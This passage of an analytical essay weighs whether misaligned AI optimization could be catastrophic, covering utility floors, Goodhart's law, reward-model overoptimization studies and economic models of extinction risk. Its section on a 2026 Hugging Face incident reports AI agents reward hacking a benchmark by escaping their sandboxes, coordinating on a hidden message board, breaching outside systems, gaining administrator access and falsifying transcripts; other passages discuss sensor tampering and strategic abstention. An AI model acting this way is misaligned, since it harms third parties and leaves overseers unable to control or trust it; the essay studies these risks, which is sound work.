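The first part comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian control would permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5, so the government lowers expected value by 4, but it is still the better choice under Maxipok.

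Forethought examines three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any civilization above some ethical threshold will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it.

Another argument is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times more valuable than nearly all the other likely uses. If so, a future that isn't devoted to the best use is almost worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this. It notes that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that this is little evidence about which arrangements people are likely to choose. Its analogy is that General Motors makes cars even though most possible arrangements of matter aren't cars.

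The remaining argument is that value has an upper bound. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(w), where w is its total wellbeing in some unit and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A future with w = 2 scores about 0.96, and one with ten times as much wellbeing scores almost exactly 1. Once a civilization is doing reasonably well, more wellbeing adds little value. Forethought finds this intuitive, and says it would not trade a guaranteed happy world of a hundred billion people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

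But the bound has to fall in a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilizations come close to it and high enough that today's world doesn't. Bounded value also makes the importance of our choices depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, such as in ancient societies or alien civilizations. And tanh also levels off at the bottom, so a hell with ten times as many victims would score barely worse than the original, which conflicts with the Infernotopia example.

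These arguments have different implications for disempowerment even if Dichotomy is true. If value has a low upper bound, a future in which a happy population lives under a benevolent AI could be close to the best possible. If only the best use of resources matters, that future is close to worthless unless the AI happens to put the rest of the universe to that use. So an upper bound could reduce the expected harm from AI much more than a utility floor would, if the survivors live well.

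Forethought's main reason for rejecting Dichotomy is that different groups could divide the universe between them. If one group uses its share well and the others don't, the future could have any value between nothing and the best, depending on the size of that group's share. An AI takeover in which people keep some territory would be one such division. Forethought also argues that we should be uncertain about all of these theories, and that averaging over them usually gives a spread of values instead of two clusters. If it is right, "disempowerment" doesn't correspond to a single point on the scale, and anyone who uses it in the argument for catastrophe has to say how much people keep and how they live.

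### Naming the event instead of the number

One way around these difficulties is to leave utility out of the claim. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. The weak version is that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will result in human extinction. Whether everyone dies doesn't depend on how anyone scores the outcome, so the claim is the same whether or not true utility has a floor.

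"Virtually any" allows for exceptions. An AI with the goal of shutting itself down immediately won't kill anyone, and an AI with a perfect specification of human values presumably won't either, if people could ever write one.

In the weak version, each goal has some amount of optimization that is deadly. In a stronger, *uniform* version, a single amount is deadly for virtually all goals. Suppose the first goal in an endless list becomes deadly at 1 unit of optimization power, the second at 2 units, and so on. The weak version holds for this list, but the uniform version fails because no single amount is enough for every goal.

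AI could be safe in practice even if the weak version is true. The deadly amount of optimization might be out of reach, designers might choose goals that don't require extreme optimization, or they might keep correcting the goal before anything terrible happens. Kovarik and colleagues think sceptics could accept the weak version and still disagree with pessimists about the amounts of optimization involved.

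A *quantitative* version would supply those amounts by relating a goal and the optimization power behind it to how good or bad the result is. For a given goal, it could identify the points at which further optimization starts to do harm, people end up worse off than with none, and people die out. Neth's happiness-and-beauty example contains the first two points but not the third, because nobody in the model can die.

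That gap is hard to close. Stating the law formally requires a mapping from outcomes in a mathematical model to outcomes in the real world, so that some of the model's outcomes count as extinction. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. They identify several conditions that a model must meet to be informative about it, each of which makes the model considerably more complicated. They suspect that the law fails in environments simple enough to formalize, even if it holds in the real world. If so, the lack of a proof would be only weak evidence that AI is safe.

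The law also covers only one of the outcomes at issue here. In it, "extinction" means the literal death of humanity, and a version that included outcomes as bad or worse would use "existential" instead. A world in which people survive like pandas, or suffer without end, isn't extinction in this sense, and extending the law to such worlds again raises the question of which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

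## Whether an optimizer gets near the lowest value

A utility floor at extinction limits how bad an AI could make the world, but the limit matters only if optimization brings the world close to it. How close the world gets depends partly on how the attributes combine, as it does in the recommendation system.

### How values combine

Suppose four attributes, each between 0 and 1, share a budget of 2 and start at 0.5 each. A robot then maximizes a proxy, the sum of the square roots of the first three attributes. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 predicts, the robot reduces the fourth attribute to 0. Square roots give diminishing returns, so it splits the budget evenly among the other three, which end at 2/3 each.

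If true utility is the arithmetic mean of the four attributes, it stays at 0.5 and people lose nothing. If it is the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product), it falls from 0.5 to 0, the lowest possible value. Both functions run from 0 to 1, so knowing that true utility has a lowest value isn't enough to work out how much people lose.

Some intermediate utility functions raise each attribute to a power r, average the results and take the r-th root. True utility after optimization is then (3/4)^(1/r) × 2/3.

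| How the attributes combine | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (r = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| r = 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| r = 1/10 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean (r approaches 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

As r gets smaller, having more of one attribute makes up less for a lack of another. Someone can therefore expect a severe loss without believing that losing one attribute destroys all value.

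The result also depends on how thoroughly the robot optimizes. When it has cut the omitted attribute to 0.01, it has collected about 98% of the gain the proxy offers, but true utility (the geometric mean) is still about 0.23. Collecting the last 2% reduces true utility to zero. A good but imperfect optimizer could therefore stop well above the lowest value.

Stopping short of the lowest value is less reassuring for attributes with a threshold. For example, air with a hundredth of its normal oxygen kills people as surely as air with none.

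### Grace's argument that small errors need not be catastrophic

In the example, the objective leaves out one attribute completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that AI systems trained on large amounts of data probably won't make this kind of mistake. She thinks Yudkowsky's examples show only that setting one component of value to zero destroys the value, which implies little about smaller errors.

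She compares human values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but only a child drawing from memory leaves out the nose. Image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She suggests that leaving out boredom is likewise a mistake a person would make when writing down human values from memory.

We can test the distinction in the four-attribute example by including the fourth attribute in the proxy but multiplying its square root by a weight that may be too low. True utility is again the geometric mean.

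| Weight on the fourth attribute | Its final level | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 0 (omitted) | 0 | 0 |

Giving the fourth attribute 10% too little weight does almost no harm, and even giving it half the correct weight leaves people with most of what they had. This supports Grace, but the result depends on the proxy having diminishing returns. If the proxy were a plain weighted sum of the attributes, a weight of 0.9 would drive the fourth attribute to zero, because the robot would gain by trading all of it away.

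Grace also points out that people's values differ, even after careful reflection, so "human values" covers a region of possible values rather than a single point. A future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. She allows for an exception if your own values would produce a vastly better future than other people's and you expected to control some of that future. A larger region contains values that differ from ours but can be kept in check by incentives, as laws do with selfish people. She expects this larger region to be smaller for more capable creatures.

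Proving that an AI's values are imperfect therefore isn't enough to show that disaster would follow. One also has to show that they are too far from ours, and Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. She thinks they could be very close, unless training accidentally produces a system that has quite different goals and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. The values of such a system could be almost anything.

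### Errors that are small in most situations

Critics of this argument can accept that a proxy does little harm if it is close to true utility in every state. They worry about errors that are tiny in most states and enormous in a few, like the spike in Cross and colleagues' proxy.

For example, suppose developers reward an AI when people judge that things are going well. An AI that tampers with the cameras and sensors so that everything looks fine earns as much reward as one that actually succeeds. More training data won't correct this if the people who label it can't detect the tampering. This problem is also unlike the differences between people's values, because nearly everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

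The critics also doubt the analogy with faces. An image generator imitates existing photographs, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. The image that a face detector scores highest usually isn't a face. Developers who want an AI to do better than any human have no examples of such performance for it to imitate, so they may have to use such a search.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), which concerns training language models with written grading criteria, argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, not its accuracy overall.

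AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* concludes that some amount of divergence from ideal values would probably be catastrophic, but that it is unclear how much it would take, or whether a system trained to match a person would diverge that far.

Grace also argues that AI systems might stop short of the lowest value because they might not be such determined optimizers. A system can make an outcome more likely without searching for every possible way to bring it about. Her example is a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules. If determined optimizers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy something less determined. Many systems might also care only about the near future. A person who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time accumulating wealth.

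This is plausible for tidying a house, but harder to believe for tasks nobody has managed, such as preventing all diseases. A system that reliably succeeds at those has to find methods people haven't thought of, and some of these may involve acquiring resources or influence nobody meant to give it. A goal only a few years away could also lead to this if the system can gain power within that time.

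### Measured overoptimization

Researchers can measure how true utility changes under stronger optimization if they choose a stand-in for that utility. The measured curves originate with Gao and colleagues (2022), who used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score as the language models moved away from their starting behaviour.

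The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew about as large.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of human feedback. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

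σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given response is relevant to a prompt. With p at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 8.7. Beyond that divergence, the ceiling stays at about 4.2 standard deviations, however hard the system optimizes. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.7.

The formula limits improvement but not decline. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough relevant comparisons, for any divergence budget some proxy built from suitable data achieves at least a fixed fraction of a similar bound. Strong optimization therefore doesn't have to end below the starting point. Their scaling law closely fitted the results when they trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

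A poor proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. In an experiment from the same paper, a revised prompt raised a proxy score for the quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only copied the expected wording. It became no more precise at finding defects, and its true performance hardly changed.

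True performance sometimes falls a long way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so accuracy can drop substantially even when behaviour has changed only slightly by this measure.

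By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model failed 141 questions that it had answered correctly before, and improved on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper calls this behaviour strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect a refusal to commit to an answer rather than wrong answers.

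Accuracy can't fall below zero, and this model's accuracy fell a long way towards it. But the researchers had the correct answers, could see the decline and could return to an earlier version. Outside such experiments, developers have to rely on fresh human feedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on updated feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

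### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a test score broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The score was a proxy for an agent's skill when working alone in an isolated environment, and it did not reflect the security of anyone outside that environment.

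OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking, which means earning a score in unintended ways, as a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They escaped their isolated environments and set up a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

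OpenAI also gave access to two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

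They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, and the attack didn't improve their scores. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot sacrifices an omitted attribute because doing so raises the proxy. Here, a mistaken belief about the proxy was enough to prompt the attack, so an AI can do harm in pursuit of a score without being good at raising it.

The pressure to join the attack was strong, but some agents resisted it. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly took part. OpenAI reports that some others refused on ethical grounds, and that at some points agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

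### How much harm it did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. SC Media's later round-up, *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, reports that agents ran code on 41 production machines and reached private repositories. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that the attackers stole no critical data.

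On a scale that runs down to extinction, this loss is very small, and people could repair most of it. But agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset cannot make anyone who read it forget its contents.

Fixing the problem also took several attempts. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance. They rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the board. By July 8, agents had made another, and three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the company then traced it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)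 summarizes the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it isolated the main model responsible, delayed training runs and tightened security. It says its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied it to these tests. In a later test, the safeguards from its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

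### Two readings of the evidence

A sceptic can point out that the observed losses were limited, people noticed them, and the companies responded. The same holds for another case in SC Media's round-up. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, and the package ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. If failures usually look like this, people will have many chances to correct an AI's objective long before the world gets near its lowest value.

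In November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal assessment, and that measuring failures such as the July attack doesn't tell us how often catastrophes will happen in the future.

The more pessimistic reading is that correction worked because people still had the power to correct. They owned the machines, could stop the tests and could read records of what the agents had done. The agents put some of that power at risk. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, not people, but human investigators used the same transcripts.

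The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current capabilities make loss of control possible.

Neither reading follows from the record alone, because people can correct most failures as long as they control the systems, even if they are about to lose that control. The July attack is some evidence against the idea that people will always notice in time, because agents rebuilt their message board within days and OpenAI learned of the attack only after it had happened.

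### When nobody can reverse the loss

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. Gao and colleagues could find the peak of their curves because they had the gold score. Developers have no such score for people's actual values, and they can't use Goldilocks' Law to locate the peak either.

This would matter much less if people could always go back after passing the peak. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that human control rules out some of the actions that would score highest, so strong optimization favours systems that resist control and makes errors harder to correct. The paper therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. The argument depends on such systems acting as agents that pursue goals, a point Grace disputes.

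If people lose the ability to correct an AI, even a modest yearly loss can add up to a very large one. Suppose the world is worth 100 points a year and an AI's mistaken objective reduces this to 90. If people fix the mistake after two years, they lose 20 points. If nobody can ever fix it and civilization lasts another million years, they lose 10 million points, even though the loss in any one year is only 10.

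A deeper but temporary fall can cause a much smaller loss. If the world drops to 0 for ten years and then recovers fully, the total loss is 1,000 points. So we can't tell from a floor under each year's value how bad the whole future could be, and an optimizer can cause an enormous loss without getting near that floor.

The comparison depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. If each year counts about 1% less than the year before, the permanent loss of 10 points a year adds up to only about 1,000. A utility function that caps the value of the whole future would also limit the total, though someone would still have to choose the cap.

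In this example, extinction removes 100 points in the first year, which is a large but finite loss. The loss is permanent because nobody remains to reverse it, so extinction also removes everything the later years would have contained.

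## How a finite loss weighs in a decision under risk

Deploying an AI that might cause extinction is a gamble, so the right choice depends on how large the possible gains and losses are as well as on which outcomes are better. Neth's balance conditions hold on any utility scale that ranks states in the same order, but a choice under risk can reverse when the scale changes, even if the order stays the same. A utility floor therefore matters more to this choice than to any other part of the argument.

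### The break-even probability

Suppose that deploying an AI raises true utility by G if things go well and lowers it by L if they go badly. If p is the probability of the bad result, the expected change is (1 − p) × G − p × L. This equals zero when

p = G / (G + L)

This value of p is the *break-even probability*. Deploying the AI has a higher expected utility than never deploying it if the risk is below this value, and a lower one if the risk is above it.

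As L grows without limit, the break-even probability falls to zero. If utility has no floor, a large enough possible loss can make any risk unacceptable, however small. A floor limits L to the distance from the status quo to the floor, so some risks are always small enough to take.

In the table, the good outcome scores 1 and extinction scores 0.

| Status quo | Bad outcome | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability |
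|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | −9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

Extinction is the worst case in the first three rows, yet the acceptable risk ranges from 10% to 90%. We can therefore infer little about the acceptable risk from a floor on utility unless we also know where the present falls between that floor and the good outcome.

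Most people will find it absurd to accept a 90% chance of extinction for any prize. That result comes from scoring the status quo at 0.1, not from the formula. A score of 0.1 means being indifferent between the present and a gamble with a 10% chance of the good outcome and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has to score the present higher. One reason to do so is that the present includes the chance of reaching a very good future later, by a safer route.

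If failure can take several forms, L is the average loss. Suppose the status quo scores 0.9, half of all failures cause extinction, and the other half leave people alive but disempowered, which scores 0.6. The average failure then scores 0.3, and the break-even probability rises from 10% to about 14%. If instead one failure in ten leads to a future worse than extinction, scored at −9, and the rest cause extinction, the break-even probability falls to about 5%.

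Neth's happiness-and-beauty example shows how much the shape of the scale matters. The table below compares x + y with its S-shaped rescaling, σ(x + y). In both rows, success adds 2 to x + y and failure subtracts 9.7.

| x + y at the start | After success | After failure | Break-even using x + y | Break-even using σ(x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −5.7 | 17% | 1.6% |
| −4 | −2 | −13.7 | 17% | 85% |

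A world that starts at 4 is already near the top of the S-shaped utility scale, so success would add almost no utility, while failure would remove almost all of it. Failure would remove little from a world that starts at −4, because it is already near the bottom. Bounding utility can therefore make a cautious person more cautious. In this example, a bound supports the sceptic only if the present is already bad.

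### Deploying now or waiting

The break-even probability compares deploying an AI with never deploying it. Developers can also wait and try to make the system safer.

Suppose a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If the good outcome has a utility of 1 and extinction has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 0.9 for deploying now and 0.95 for deploying later. The delay adds 0.05, or 5% of the difference between the two outcomes. The utility of the status quo doesn't affect this figure, because the world ends up in one of those two outcomes either way. Someone who assigns the status quo a utility of 0.5 would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% if the only alternative were to give up AI forever, but should still prefer a 5% risk to a 10% one.

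The status quo does affect how long it is worth waiting for the safer system. Suppose the next 1,000 years count equally, and each scores 1 after success and 0 after extinction. If each year of the status quo scores 0.5, the longest worthwhile wait is about 111 years. At 0.1 it is about 59 years, and at 0.9 it is the whole period. If only the next 100 years count, the limits at 0.5 and 0.1 are about 11 and 6 years.

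A utility floor does little to weaken this argument for waiting, because the argument still holds as long as the difference between success and failure is sizeable. The argument also assumes that waiting reduces the risk. If a competitor deploys an equally dangerous system in the meantime, the delay achieves nothing. Other dangers also continue during the wait. If they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, 50 years of waiting adds almost 5 percentage points of risk and cancels nearly all the benefit.

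### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an economic model of AI growth and existential risk, assigns death a utility of 0. The loss from extinction is therefore the remaining utility of everyone alive, plus the utility of the people who would have lived later. Jones sets the utility of being alive using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how people trade money against small risks of death. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000.

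The other important quantity is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, the utility of a year at γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c. This equals 6 at today's average, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. At γ = 1, utility is 6 + log c, which has no upper limit.

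With that ceiling, even infinite consumption would gain people only 1 point, while extinction would lose them 6. The break-even probability of extinction is therefore 1/7, or about 14%. Jones's figure for this case is 7.1%, because he also counts the 2% annual growth that people would enjoy without AI, which would bring them closer to the ceiling.

His acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is expected welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare if AI succeeds. This is the break-even formula with the welfare of extinction set to 0, since the gain is U₁ − U₀ and the loss is U₀. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that is acceptable under the model. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

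| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or below, any chance of survival would justify a gamble on infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2 or 3, even an 8% risk is too high to justify the gamble.

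Jones calls utility bounded when γ is above 1, but it is bounded only from above. Utility, 7 − 1/c, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it drops below the score for death when consumption is less than a seventh of today's average, or about $5,700 a year. Consumption in the model only rises, so his results don't depend on what happens when consumption is that low, and the model's caution comes from the upper bound.

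In a simpler version of the model, people choose how long to keep running a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. At first, a year of life is worth six times consumption, so the expected yearly loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, this multiple rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

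At γ = 1 people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the initial cost is 12% of consumption, and they should not start.

These answers are for a person with average American consumption. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption. For that person, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. Two people with the same utility function can therefore disagree about whether to run the AI only because one is poorer.

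### Longer lives and distant generations

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, however rich people already are. In Jones's baseline, people discount future utility by 1% a year for time and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, and growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

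Limiting each year's utility also doesn't limit the total if people hardly discount the future. If AI doesn't raise life expectancy, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, even if AI would make consumption infinite. This is because the risk is of losing an endless future, and AI can improve each year of it only by a limited amount.

When AI also lengthens lives, less discounting raises the acceptable risk instead. Jones lowers the total discount rate without AI to 0.55%, so that halving the death rate reduces it to 0.05%. The acceptable risk for infinite consumption then rises to about 91% at γ = 2. This is partly because a lower death rate with the same birth rate makes the population grow faster forever. But Jones also gives an example without permanent population growth, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live.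 Someone who adds up everyone's utility would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as 10% of people dying for certain. Many people think the first is worse, which Jones says could justify lower limits. He also notes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced, and to apply calculations like his only to the risk that remains.

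Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of futures, including ones where an AI takes over and people die out only later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would often reject AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work if the risk could not be brought to zero. This result fails only if yearly utility has no upper limit, because the benefits of success can then outweigh the loss of the future. In both models, removing the upper limit on utility makes people more willing to gamble.

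### Likely disasters and tiny probabilities

Growiec and Prettner report that, in interviews by early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had put the chance of an AI disaster at about 10–25%. These are guesses, but risks of this size still matter even if utility has a floor. They exceed Jones's limits of 4.9% and 1.9% for rapid growth alone. If AI also doubles life expectancy, they fall below his limits, except perhaps at the very top of the range. Anyone who rejects such a gamble therefore has to dispute that benefit or some other part of the model.

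Others argue that preventing disaster should come before almost everything else, even if disaster is extremely unlikely, because so much would be lost. A finite worst-case loss can defeat this argument. If the status quo scores 0.9 and success scores 1, a one-in-a-million risk of disaster outweighs the 0.1 gain from success only if the loss is at least about 100,000, but if the worst case is extinction, with a score of 0, the loss is only 0.9.

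This reply works only if the floor is fairly high. Suppose the floor were 10²² times as far below zero as success is above it, and failure meant a future that bad. The break-even probability of failure would then be less than one in 10²², and nobody could estimate the risk accurately enough to know that it was below the break-even point.

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* makes the classic argument that the size of the future makes reducing existential risk the overriding priority. Suppose civilization could last another billion years and every year counts equally. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 10 million years of civilization, and reducing it by one in a billion is still worth a year.

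If the value of the future has an upper limit, and the next thousand years would supply nearly all of it, then reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is still worth about ten of those years on average. Reducing it by one in a billion is worth only about 30 seconds. There is therefore still a strong reason to prevent likely disasters, but almost no reason to pursue tiny reductions in risk.

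*Fanaticism* is philosophers' term for letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override a moderate outcome that is certain. Forethought points out that bounded value is one way to avoid it. If value is bounded, then for any given sacrifice, some probability is so low that no outcome, however good, could justify making it. A utility floor has the same effect for disasters.

But avoiding fanaticism in this way creates another problem. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate it with a series of small trades, which also works for losses. Most people would call a 99% chance of losing 10 worse than a certain loss of 1. A 98% chance of losing 100 seems worse still, and a 97% chance of losing 1,000 seems even worse than that. At each step the loss grows tenfold while the probability falls by only a hundredth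 of its previous value.

After 2,000 steps, the probability is about two in a billion and the loss is 10²⁰⁰⁰. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this tiny risk must be worse than the certain loss at the start. To reject this conclusion, one must reject at least one of those two assumptions.

With a utility floor, one step in the chain fails. Suppose no loss can count for more than 100. A person would then prefer a 97% chance of losing 1,000 to a 98% chance of losing 100, because both losses count as equally bad and the first is less likely. They would still prefer the 97% chance if it threatened a million times as many victims. If utility approaches the floor smoothly, the chain still breaks, but later and less abruptly. Beckstead and Thomas call theories of this kind *timid*.

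Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that accepting the fanatical verdict is better than accepting the consequences of avoiding it. By contrast, Christiano proves that unbounded utility leads to contradictions under principles that are hard to give up. A utility floor avoids the contradictions but requires indifference, at some point, to making a disaster much larger. This indifference is harder to accept about pain than about lost happiness.

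Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% can reject every fanatical gamble and still refuse to deploy the AI.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that under certain conditions the expected benefit of securing one more unit of future consumption is infinite. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

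The theorem combines a claim about probability with one about utility. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. People can estimate the width from data, but no finite amount of data rules out a very wide curve. When they average over the possible widths, the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as an inverse power of its size. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed or, in Weitzman's term, *fat-tailed*.

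Weitzman uses the same family of utility functions as Jones. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², which grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the far tail, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, while the probability falls only as a power of that size. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, because the value grows faster than the probability falls.

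Read literally, this means people should sacrifice nearly all their income to limit warming, but Weitzman didn't recommend that. He thought the theorem showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations could be badly wrong if they left out unlikely disasters. As an illustration, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries, estimates he called extremely crude. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers whose worst case might be comparable, but felt that climate change was more worrying.

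Weitzman saw that a floor on consumption would remove the infinity, and he added one. People die if consumption falls to a level D, and death scores 0. He sets D using λ, the value of a person's life as a multiple of their consumption. For γ = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ), as a fraction of current consumption. If λ is 100, as estimates for an individual life suggested, the floor is about 1%. He thought λ for civilization as a whole could be much higher, and a λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

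Under the theorem, the expected benefit for any fixed amount of data grows without limit as λ grows. If λ is fixed instead, enough data brings the expected benefit close to its true, finite value. Weitzman concluded that bounding utility replaces infinity with a number that may be enormous and that depends on a bound nobody understands well. He thought the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited.

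His function also shows how the floor would affect a gamble on AI. At γ = 2, the present is λ points above death and at most 1 point below the ceiling, so the break-even probability of death in a gamble for infinite consumption is 1/(1 + λ). That is about 1% with λ at 100 and about 0.1% with λ at 1,000. Jones's function has the same form with λ at 6, which gives the earlier figure of 14%. (Jones values a year of life and Weitzman a whole life, so their estimates measure different things.) All three worst cases are finite, but the highest break-even probability is more than a hundred times the lowest.

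### Replies from Nordhaus, Pindyck and Millner

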